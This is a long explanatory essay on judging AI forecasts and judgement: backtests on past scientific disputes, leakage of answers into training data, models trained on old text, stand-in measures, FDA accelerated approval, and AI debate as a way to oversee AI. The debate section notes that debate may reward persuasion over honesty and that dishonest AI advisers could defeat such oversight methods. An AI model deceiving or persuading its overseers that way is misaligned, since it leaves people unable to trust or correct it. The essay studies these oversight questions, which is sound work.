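Citations mostly measure attention. The 1993 studies of vitamin E and heart disease were still collecting favourable citations years after a large trial had contradicted them. An award is closer to a judgement of quality, but it reflects a committee's opinion at the time, much as the audience's preference for Shapley reflected opinion in 1920. Ye and colleagues call their tasks "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check a citation count, but the count only stands in for an idea's quality and also depends on how visible the paper was. The systems could see the authors' names, so they could have done well by recognising famous ones.

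In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had an AI model write 125 astronomy research questions from papers published before 2021, and compared them with questions made by inserting randomly chosen results into a template. Later papers took up 96% of the AI's questions and 73% of the template questions. But they answered only 15% of the AI's questions and 11% of the template questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI had mostly asked broad questions, which many papers touched on and few resolved.

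An AI judge assigned those labels, and it may have reported progress too often. When Mao paired questions with evidence meant for other questions, the judge still reported relevant progress 20% of the time. Human labels don't provide a firm standard for checking the judge either, because two people who independently labelled 90 cases agreed on fewer than half.

A backtest on expert disputes would use verdicts instead of citations. That is a better target, but verdicts are much scarcer.

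### When the model has seen the answer

The training data of every leading AI model includes the finding that bacteria cause ulcers. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions, instructing the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If the models had done so, they should have performed equally well on questions settled before and after their training data ended. They did much better on the questions settled before, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap.

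The earlier questions might just have been easier, so the team also compared two models on questions from late 2024, a period that only one model's training data covered. DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have seen the answers, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, which couldn't, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned anything after the cutoff, yet their gap was larger than that of other models. The instruction also closed only 33% of the gap for politics, compared with 91% for business. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, famous scientific disputes are among the worst material for a backtest, and obscure ones are safer.

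Leaks are one reason to distrust claims that AI has beaten people in backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such claim, based on 177 old questions. The AI first scored 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Its score improved to 0.0934 after researchers rescaled its probabilities.

### Models trained on old text

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the dispute ended. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. Continental drift would be a fair test for this model, because by then Wegener had made his case but geologists hadn't yet changed their minds. The model couldn't score well by repeating the majority view, since most of the geologists in its training data would have thought Wegener was wrong.

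*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model half that size trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff in 1840. For newer disputes, other researchers have trained models with cutoffs in each year from 2000 to 2024, though the largest has only 4 billion parameters.

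Even these models contain some information from after their cutoffs. Talkie, for example, can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals that libraries had catalogued under the year the series began. This is how a volume that mentioned the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into a collection meant to end in 1913. But in their tests, at most 0.9% of any model's answers included information about an event after its cutoff.

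The bigger problem is the models' lack of knowledge. TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 6% of the pre-1913 events it was asked about, and talkie 35% of the pre-1931 events. On hard school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 28%, talkie 36%, and a small modern model 52%. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie was best at recognising authentic wording from the period, but when it had to produce its own answers it scored 23 on knowledge, against 98 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

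Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Current models trained only on old text are far too weak for that, and probably too weak to judge a dispute among geologists. Levine and colleagues expect to collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but still well behind the systems whose judgement people most want to test.

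### Training on questions that have since resolved

Developers can test a modern model fairly on questions settled after its training data ended, and can also use them for training. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model by rewarding it according to its Brier score.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket. Every event came after the model's release in July 2025. The model searched a news archive that showed only articles published by the date of each forecast, and it made forecasts on several dates per event, so each outcome provided almost four lessons. The team then tested it on events from March to May 2026:

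| Brier score (lower is better) | Equal chance for every outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo, 230 events | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| FutureX | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 |

These scores are higher than the earlier ones because many of the questions had several possible outcomes, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Training does improve the scores, but modestly. The improvement doesn't seem to depend on using the Brier score, since *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested several scoring formulas on 965 new questions and found improvements with all of them.

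The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on questions like these. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) still found superforecasters ahead on ForecastBench, where the best model scored 0.101. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up since then, because the human scores come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

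*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters' lead over a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus shrank from 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points in summer 2026. The 0.26-point lead could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

Most of these questions are about news events that are settled within weeks or months. Researchers don't know how much of this skill carries over to scientific disputes that last for decades. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists how AI does on less conventional questions as the main thing left to learn. One discouraging sign comes from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), which found that models that reason well about science aren't reliably good at predicting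 its results.

### When the tester knows the answer

The person who writes a test question about a settled dispute usually knows the outcome, even if the model doesn't. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, first published in 1975) measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and saw four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

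Students who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. In all of them, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he asked students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high.

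The outcome students had read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who had read of a British victory thought it important that British officers had learned caution from their defeats, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory thought it fairly irrelevant. This is a serious problem for backtests, because someone has to choose the evidence, and knowing the outcome can affect that choice. The ulcer file at the start of this section has this weakness, because someone who knew how the dispute ended picked its few facts. Setting the file in 1988 also made the outcome easier to predict, because the first large treatment trial had just come out.

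Testers can reduce this bias by choosing material according to a rule, such as every review article on ulcers from a given year, and by copying the question from a source of the time. They can also limit the evidence to what was available at several dates, say 1980, 1984 and 1988, and report all the scores. Writing questions before anybody knows the answer removes the bias completely, but testers then have to wait for the answers. Mao froze 200 astronomy questions in August 2026 and plans to score them on papers published from 2027 to 2030.

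### Open disputes and wrong verdicts

If testers score only settled disputes, their test will be biased towards easy questions, just as early answers are. They could use only one of Greenwald's 13 controversies in psychology. They can include the rest by asking what experts will have concluded by a certain date and counting "still open" as a possible outcome. A system that predicted in 1974 that either side would quickly win the dispute over judgement under uncertainty would then rightly get a bad score.

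Experts may later overturn a verdict, as they have for many medical practices. Suppose 5% of the verdicts in a backtest are wrong. A system that was certain of the truth every time would score 0.05, while one that was certain of the experts' verdict every time would score a perfect zero. Training on such verdicts would teach a system to repeat the experts' mistakes. Testers can limit this problem by preferring verdicts that later measurements have confirmed, as with continental drift, and by rescoring whenever a verdict changes. They should also ignore small differences between systems that already score close to zero.

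### How to score void questions

Testers could drop questions whose concepts scientists later abandoned, or give every system the same fixed score on them. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* did something similar when its model failed to produce a forecast, counting the failure as 0.25 in one version and 1.0 in another. But a fixed score would be the same whatever the system answered, so it would not reward the system for noticing that a question rests on a doubtful concept.

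A better method is to make "void" an outcome that systems can predict. Each system would divide 100% among yes, no, still open and void, and the tester would add up the four squared errors. Suppose the question, asked in 1887, is whether physicists will agree by 1930 that the earth moves through the ether at more than 10 kilometres a second. Most had stopped using the ether by then, so the outcome is void:

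| Forecast | Yes | No | Still open | Void | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.66 |
| Cautious | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 1.22 |
| Equal chances | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |

The cautious forecaster also favoured the wrong answer but is penalised less because it allowed that the question might be void. A system couldn't exploit this by calling everything void. If it were sure the answer was yes, and was right, but still put 30% on void, its penalty would be 0.18 instead of zero. For disputes that did reach a verdict, testers should also rescale the yes and no probabilities to add up to 100% and report an ordinary Brier score, which measures how well the system picks the winning side.

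Somebody still has to decide which questions are void. Mao helps by labelling what happened to a question separately from what happened to its premise, since researchers sometimes answer a question by showing that its premise was false. Reviewers will still disagree about cases like Prout's whole-number hypothesis, which one reviewer might label wrong and another void. Testers could then average the scores under each reviewer's label, so that a system isn't penalized heavily for being unsure about a case on which the reviewers themselves disagree.

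## What can be used while the verdict is pending?

A backtest can show how good an AI system's judgement has been in the past, but a council that has to vote on a rent cap this year needs a way to assess the forecast in front of it. The council won't have the final count of rental homes for ten years. Until then it can use several substitutes for the answer:

| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out |
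|---|---|---|
| Stand-in measure | Early results, such as building permits in the first two years | An estimate of the later result |
| Predicted verdict | Guesses about what other people would conclude | An estimate of those people's judgement |
| Argument before a judge | Two AI systems' cases for different answers | The judge's choice |
| Consistency check | One system's answers to related questions | Any contradictions between them |

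### The surrogate index

A stand-in measure is an early observation used in place of the outcome that matters, as when doctors check whether a tumour has shrunk instead of waiting to see how long the patient lives. There are often several such measures, and they may suggest different outcomes. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine them into one estimate.

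Their method needs two sets of data. The first includes who received a treatment and the early results, but not the long-term outcome. The second, which can come from another place or time, includes the early results and the long-term outcome, but doesn't need to include who was treated. Researchers use the second set to learn how early results predict the long-term outcome, then apply that prediction to the first.

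Suppose records from other cities show that a city has 60 more rental homes eight years later for every 100 extra building permits in a two-year period, and 90 fewer for every 100 rental homes that landlords sell to people who will live in them. (These numbers are invented.) If the cap leads to 500 fewer permits and 300 more sales in its first two years, the index predicts a loss of 570 rental homes, 300 from the drop in permits and 270 from the extra sales.

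This estimate is right only if the council knows how much of the change in permits and sales was due to the cap, which is easy to find out in a randomized experiment but hard in a single city. The link between early and late results also has to be the same in this city as in the others.

The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the cap affects the final number of homes only through the early results in the index. More exactly, once researchers know a city's early results and its earlier characteristics, learning whether it had a cap must not improve their prediction of the final number. The assumption would fail if landlords under a cap also stopped repairing their buildings, and some became uninhabitable in year eight. Athey and colleagues point out that nobody can test surrogacy with the two sets of data alone. The test needs long-term outcomes for the people or cities that had the treatment,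 and those are missing.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on an experiment whose outcomes were already known. In the late 1980s, officials in Riverside, California, randomly assigned welfare recipients to a programme that pressed them to take any job they could find. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid the later Riverside results and estimated them from the early ones, using records from three other places in California to build the index.

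| Data used | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so anyone who assumed at 18 months that it would last would have overestimated the nine-year average by more than 80%. The index was very close by then, but the nine-year average includes those 18 months, so the index had to predict only the other five sixths. After nine months, the index was still a third too low, and nobody in 1990 could have known when to start trusting it. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of early measures that have correctly predicted long-term results in several studies. That would help with future programmes similar to those already studied,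 but researchers would have to finish the long studies first.

### Early results on online platforms

Internet companies run thousands of experiments a year and can seldom wait for long-term results, so they have more experience with this problem than almost anyone. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared estimates from 14 days of data with the effects measured on day 63 in 200 tests at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but agreement is likely when a change has little effect. Among the changes that were clearly beneficial on day 63, the early estimates identified at most 79%.

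*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and do harm in the long run, or the reverse. They also thought published work exaggerates how often this happens, because reversals are more interesting to read about.

The exceptions matter for AI, though, because several involve the quality of what people see. Facebook once turned off some quality filters, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An AI system trained to maximise activity in the first month would have learned to promote clickbait. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

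### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on stand-in measures since 1992, when it began granting accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can sell such a drug once a trial shows an effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, the measure is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company then has to run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA can convert the approval to a regular one or withdraw it.

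Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed the 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017. (A drug can have several approvals, one for each use.)

| Did patients live longer or better? | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Yes | 20 |
| Not shown | 19 |
| No result yet, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

About half of the approvals with results had led to a proven benefit for patients. Some of the other drugs may help too, because a trial can be too small to detect a benefit, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides its effect on survival. We also can't tell from these approvals how many useful drugs failed on the early measure and never reached patients.

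The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 approvals to regular ones, so at least nine drugs passed without evidence that patients lived longer or better. They could pass because the agency often accepted a second stand-in measure as confirmation of the first. Among 48 conversions of drugs approved between 2013 and 2023, 19 relied on longer survival, 21 on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and seven on how tumours responded. One followed a trial with a negative result. Someone who treated regular approval as the final answer would therefore have marked some predictions correct although nobody had checked whether patients lived longer or better.

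The results are similar over a longer period. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, counted 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 to full approval and withdrawn 30, and 34 were still awaiting a decision. In 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials that supported the conversions, patients lived significantly longer. Only 35 of these trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

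Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal took 3.8, but these figures understate the delay because they leave out approvals still awaiting a decision. Drugs that lengthened life were also converted sooner, after a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the others, so the first few years of results made the approvals look better than they were.

### Predicting what other people will say

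People can also pay forecasters to predict a verdict before it exists. Ordinary forecasting contests reward accuracy, so they can't pay out on a question until it is answered, which may take decades. In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and the organisers can pay out as soon as both groups have answered. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest forecasts. If forecasters expect the others to aim for the truth, the best way to match them is to do the same.

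In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and paid others according to what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. The method could also cover questions that no event will settle, such as how many rental homes the city would have had without the cap.

But it rewards forecasters for predicting opinion, even when they know better. An astronomer paid in 1920 to predict other astronomers' views would have done well to say that spiral nebulae were small and nearby, whatever she believed. The answer also depends on whose opinion is being predicted. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', so a forecaster could have earned a perfect score with either estimate, depending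 on which group she had to predict. The 2021 experiment doesn't remove this worry, since it could measure accuracy only on questions with known answers.

Developers can train a model to predict what people would conclude about a new question if they took their time. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the web page of a project by Owain Evans and colleagues, gives the example of a headline claiming that San Juan's city council had voted to impeach its mayor. Most people can guess in seconds whether the headline is true, but they would need to do some research to be sure. Because careful judgements are expensive to collect, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a model on many quick judgements and a few careful ones.

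The team collected more than 25,000 judgements on political statements and rough numerical estimates but concluded that the data had serious limitations, so the project gives no reliable figure for how well this works.

Even a perfect model of this kind would repeat the mistakes of the people it imitates. Suppose a panel is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and a model predicts the panel's answer correctly 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model's answer is right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A better model could raise that to 80% at most. More thought won't always correct the panel's mistakes. Geologists in 1930 could have reflected on continental drift for years and still rejected it, because the sea-floor evidence that later changed their minds had not yet been collected.

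### Debates between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two systems debate in front of a human judge. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. For example, one system might claim that a rent cap in another city destroyed 5,000 rental homes, and the other might reply that the study behind this number counted homes that were only empty for repairs. The judge then has to check only that point instead of the whole literature.

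Experiments have given mixed results. Debate has helped human judges more than a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. But in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) knew of no public test with human judges in which debate, or any similar method, had beaten a leading AI model that argued for the answer it favoured. That comparison is fairer because people normally ask an AI for its best answer.

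Jiang, Chen and colleagues think debate gives AI systems a reason to be persuasive rather than honest. Their paper, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), presented at a conference in July, proposes an alternative in which two AI advisers who disagree try to find the answer together, much as opposing scientists do in an adversarial collaboration. In each round, the advisers identify the point their disagreement depends on, and each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker AI model reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

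Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level. On each question, only one of the two advisers had started with the right answer.

| What the judge had to work with | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Each adviser's separate argument | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The new method beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, advisers and test. But debate was a weak baseline here, since a judge could have been right half the time by tossing a coin between the two advisers' answers. Always accepting the stronger adviser's answer would have scored 64.6%, better than either method, though the judge would have had to know which adviser was stronger.

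The judge also contributed little. The advisers nearly always came to agree, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of the final answers were wrong, mostly because the adviser who had started with the right answer gave it up. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". They assumed the advisers were trying to be honest, and acknowledge that dishonest ones could defeat either method.

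The researchers could count these mistakes because they had an answer key. In an open dispute, two advisers who had talked each other into a mistake would look the same as two who had found the truth. These disagreements were also easier to resolve, since one adviser already had the right answer and the other had made an error. In 1860, two honest advisers could have discussed Mercury's orbit for as long as they liked and still agreed that an unseen planet was the best explanation.

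### Research that makes people more confident in wrong answers

Human judges have their own weaknesses. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people in the UK 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They revised their estimates after seeing the answer and argument of an AI model, GPT-4, and gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right 75% of the time.

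After this research, the participants were right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. It was still of some use, because they became somewhat less confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model, but the list didn't help them. When the model's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

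Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model. That is weak evidence when a person doesn't know the field well enough to recognise a contradiction, and weaker still in an open dispute, because the contradicting fact may not exist yet. The council's staff could spend a month looking for a flaw in the rent forecast, find none, and become more confident without good reason.

The participants weren't experts, and GPT-4 is an old model, so the result may not apply to specialists who check newer systems. But better models could make the problem worse, because people have more reason to trust a system that is usually right. As a precaution, the judges could assess the arguments without knowing which answer the AI system would give.

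### Looking for contradictions

The council can find some mistakes today, without knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI system gives a 60% chance that the cap will reduce the number of rental homes by more than 3%, and in a separate conversation gives a 70% chance of a reduction of more than 5%. Every reduction of more than 5% is also a reduction of more than 3%, so at least one of these probabilities must be wrong.

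In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such checks on AI systems whose answers are hard to grade. They found that a chess program stronger than any human sometimes rated equivalent positions differently. GPT-4 made forecasts in which sporting records got worse over time, which is impossible. Paleka and other colleagues later reported that AI forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency can therefore help people choose between systems before the outcomes are known.

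But a consistent system may still be wrong about everything. If it answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, its probabilities for a claim and its opposite always add up to 100%, but its answers give the council no information. Lorentz's theory of the ether was consistent too, and it predicted the same results as Einstein's. If developers rewarded a system only for consistency, it could learn to repeat one mistake in every answer.

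### Provisional decisions

All of these substitutes can fail, and the council still has to decide. It could adopt the cap provisionally and set a date to review it, much as the FDA does with accelerated approval. The agency's experience suggests that a review date achieves little unless someone has already started collecting the evidence. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to require companies to start the trial before accelerated approval.

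Deadlines can still pass without an answer. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026), 18 of 67 US cancer drugs awaiting confirmation were past the deadline for their trials. In such cases the drug normally stays on sale, so delay favours the company. The council could do the opposite and let the cap lapse unless it votes for renewal. Neither rule is right for every decision, but the council should choose one before it knows which side a delay will help.

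A decision-maker also loses power once a provisional decision becomes permanent. Edward Cliff, quoted in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), says that after regular approval the FDA has a harder time getting further trials finished on time and withdrawing a drug.

### A dated record of claims

The FDA also publishes a useful public list, *Ongoing*, of cancer approvals that still await confirmation. It gives the date of each approval, the trial the company must complete, and the date by which the company originally expected to finish it. Because the original date stays on the list, readers can easily see when a company has fallen behind.

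The council could keep a similar record of its AI system's forecast:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In December 2036 the city will have at least 3% fewer rental homes than it would have had without the cap |
| Source | The name and version of the AI system, December 2026 |
| Probability | 70% |
| What would settle it | A comparison with cities chosen now, by a method that economists on both sides have accepted |
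| What would make it void | A court strikes down the cap before 2029, or the city stops counting rental homes separately |
| Early signs to check | Permits and sales by the end of 2028 |
| If there is no agreed estimate by 2037 | Record the claim as still open |

The recorded claim has to be worded narrowly, because a claim can fail in one form and succeed in another. For example, a record that said only that belantamab mafodotin, a drug for a cancer of the bone marrow, "works" would have been impossible to score. The FDA approved the drug for use on its own in August 2020 and withdrew that approval in February 2023, according to FDA's *Withdrawn*. A trial had found it no better than existing treatments. Late in 2025 the agency approved it again as part of a combination that beat standard treatment, according to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology*.

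AI developers could keep the same kind of record for their training data. If they noted which answers they had rewarded based on a stand-in measure or a majority opinion, they could find and correct those answers once the dispute was settled. For example, after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, developers could have looked up every answer that had treated the hypothesis as fact. The model trained on those answers might no longer be in use by then, but developers often reuse data for later models.

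### The costs of waiting and of being wrong

Waiting for certainty also has a downside. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effects of early access to drugs under 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020. About 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, received these drugs before the FDA had converted the approvals to regular ones or withdrawn them. By the end of 2022, early access had given these patients about 76,000 extra years of life in total and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion.

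Early approval added many years of life overall, but three approvals, for skin and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of them. More than half of the patients received drugs that hadn't been shown to lengthen life, and 17% received drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew. The cost per extra year of life ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. The estimate doesn't count side effects from drugs that didn't help the patients who took them.

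People can act on weaker evidence when they can easily reverse the decision. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being right, and the answer will come in five years. Acting on the claim gains 10 a year if it is right and loses 8 a year if it is wrong. Compared with waiting, acting now has an expected value of 5 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8), or 14. If undoing a wrong decision would add a loss of 20, the expected loss from that is 0.4 × 20, or 8, and acting is still better. If it would add a loss of 50, the expected loss is 20, and waiting is better.

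The calculation assumes that the experts will eventually reach an answer. If they never do, waiting for them has the same effect as rejecting the claim, even though nobody decided to reject it.

Some steps are also less reversible than they look. The council can repeal a rent cap after three years, but repeal won't replace the buildings that developers decided not to build in the meantime. Developers might respond differently to a cap they expect to end soon, in which case a three-year trial would reveal little about a permanent cap.

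For the most dangerous decisions about AI, the loss from a mistake can outweigh almost any gain from acting early. In the same example, if the chance of being right rises to 99% and the loss from a mistake rises to 10,000, the expected loss is 100, twice the most anyone could gain in five years. A company that runs a model on its own computers can shut it down if a safety assessment turns out to be wrong, provided it notices in time and the model hasn't already done serious harm. But it can't recall a model once it has published the weights.
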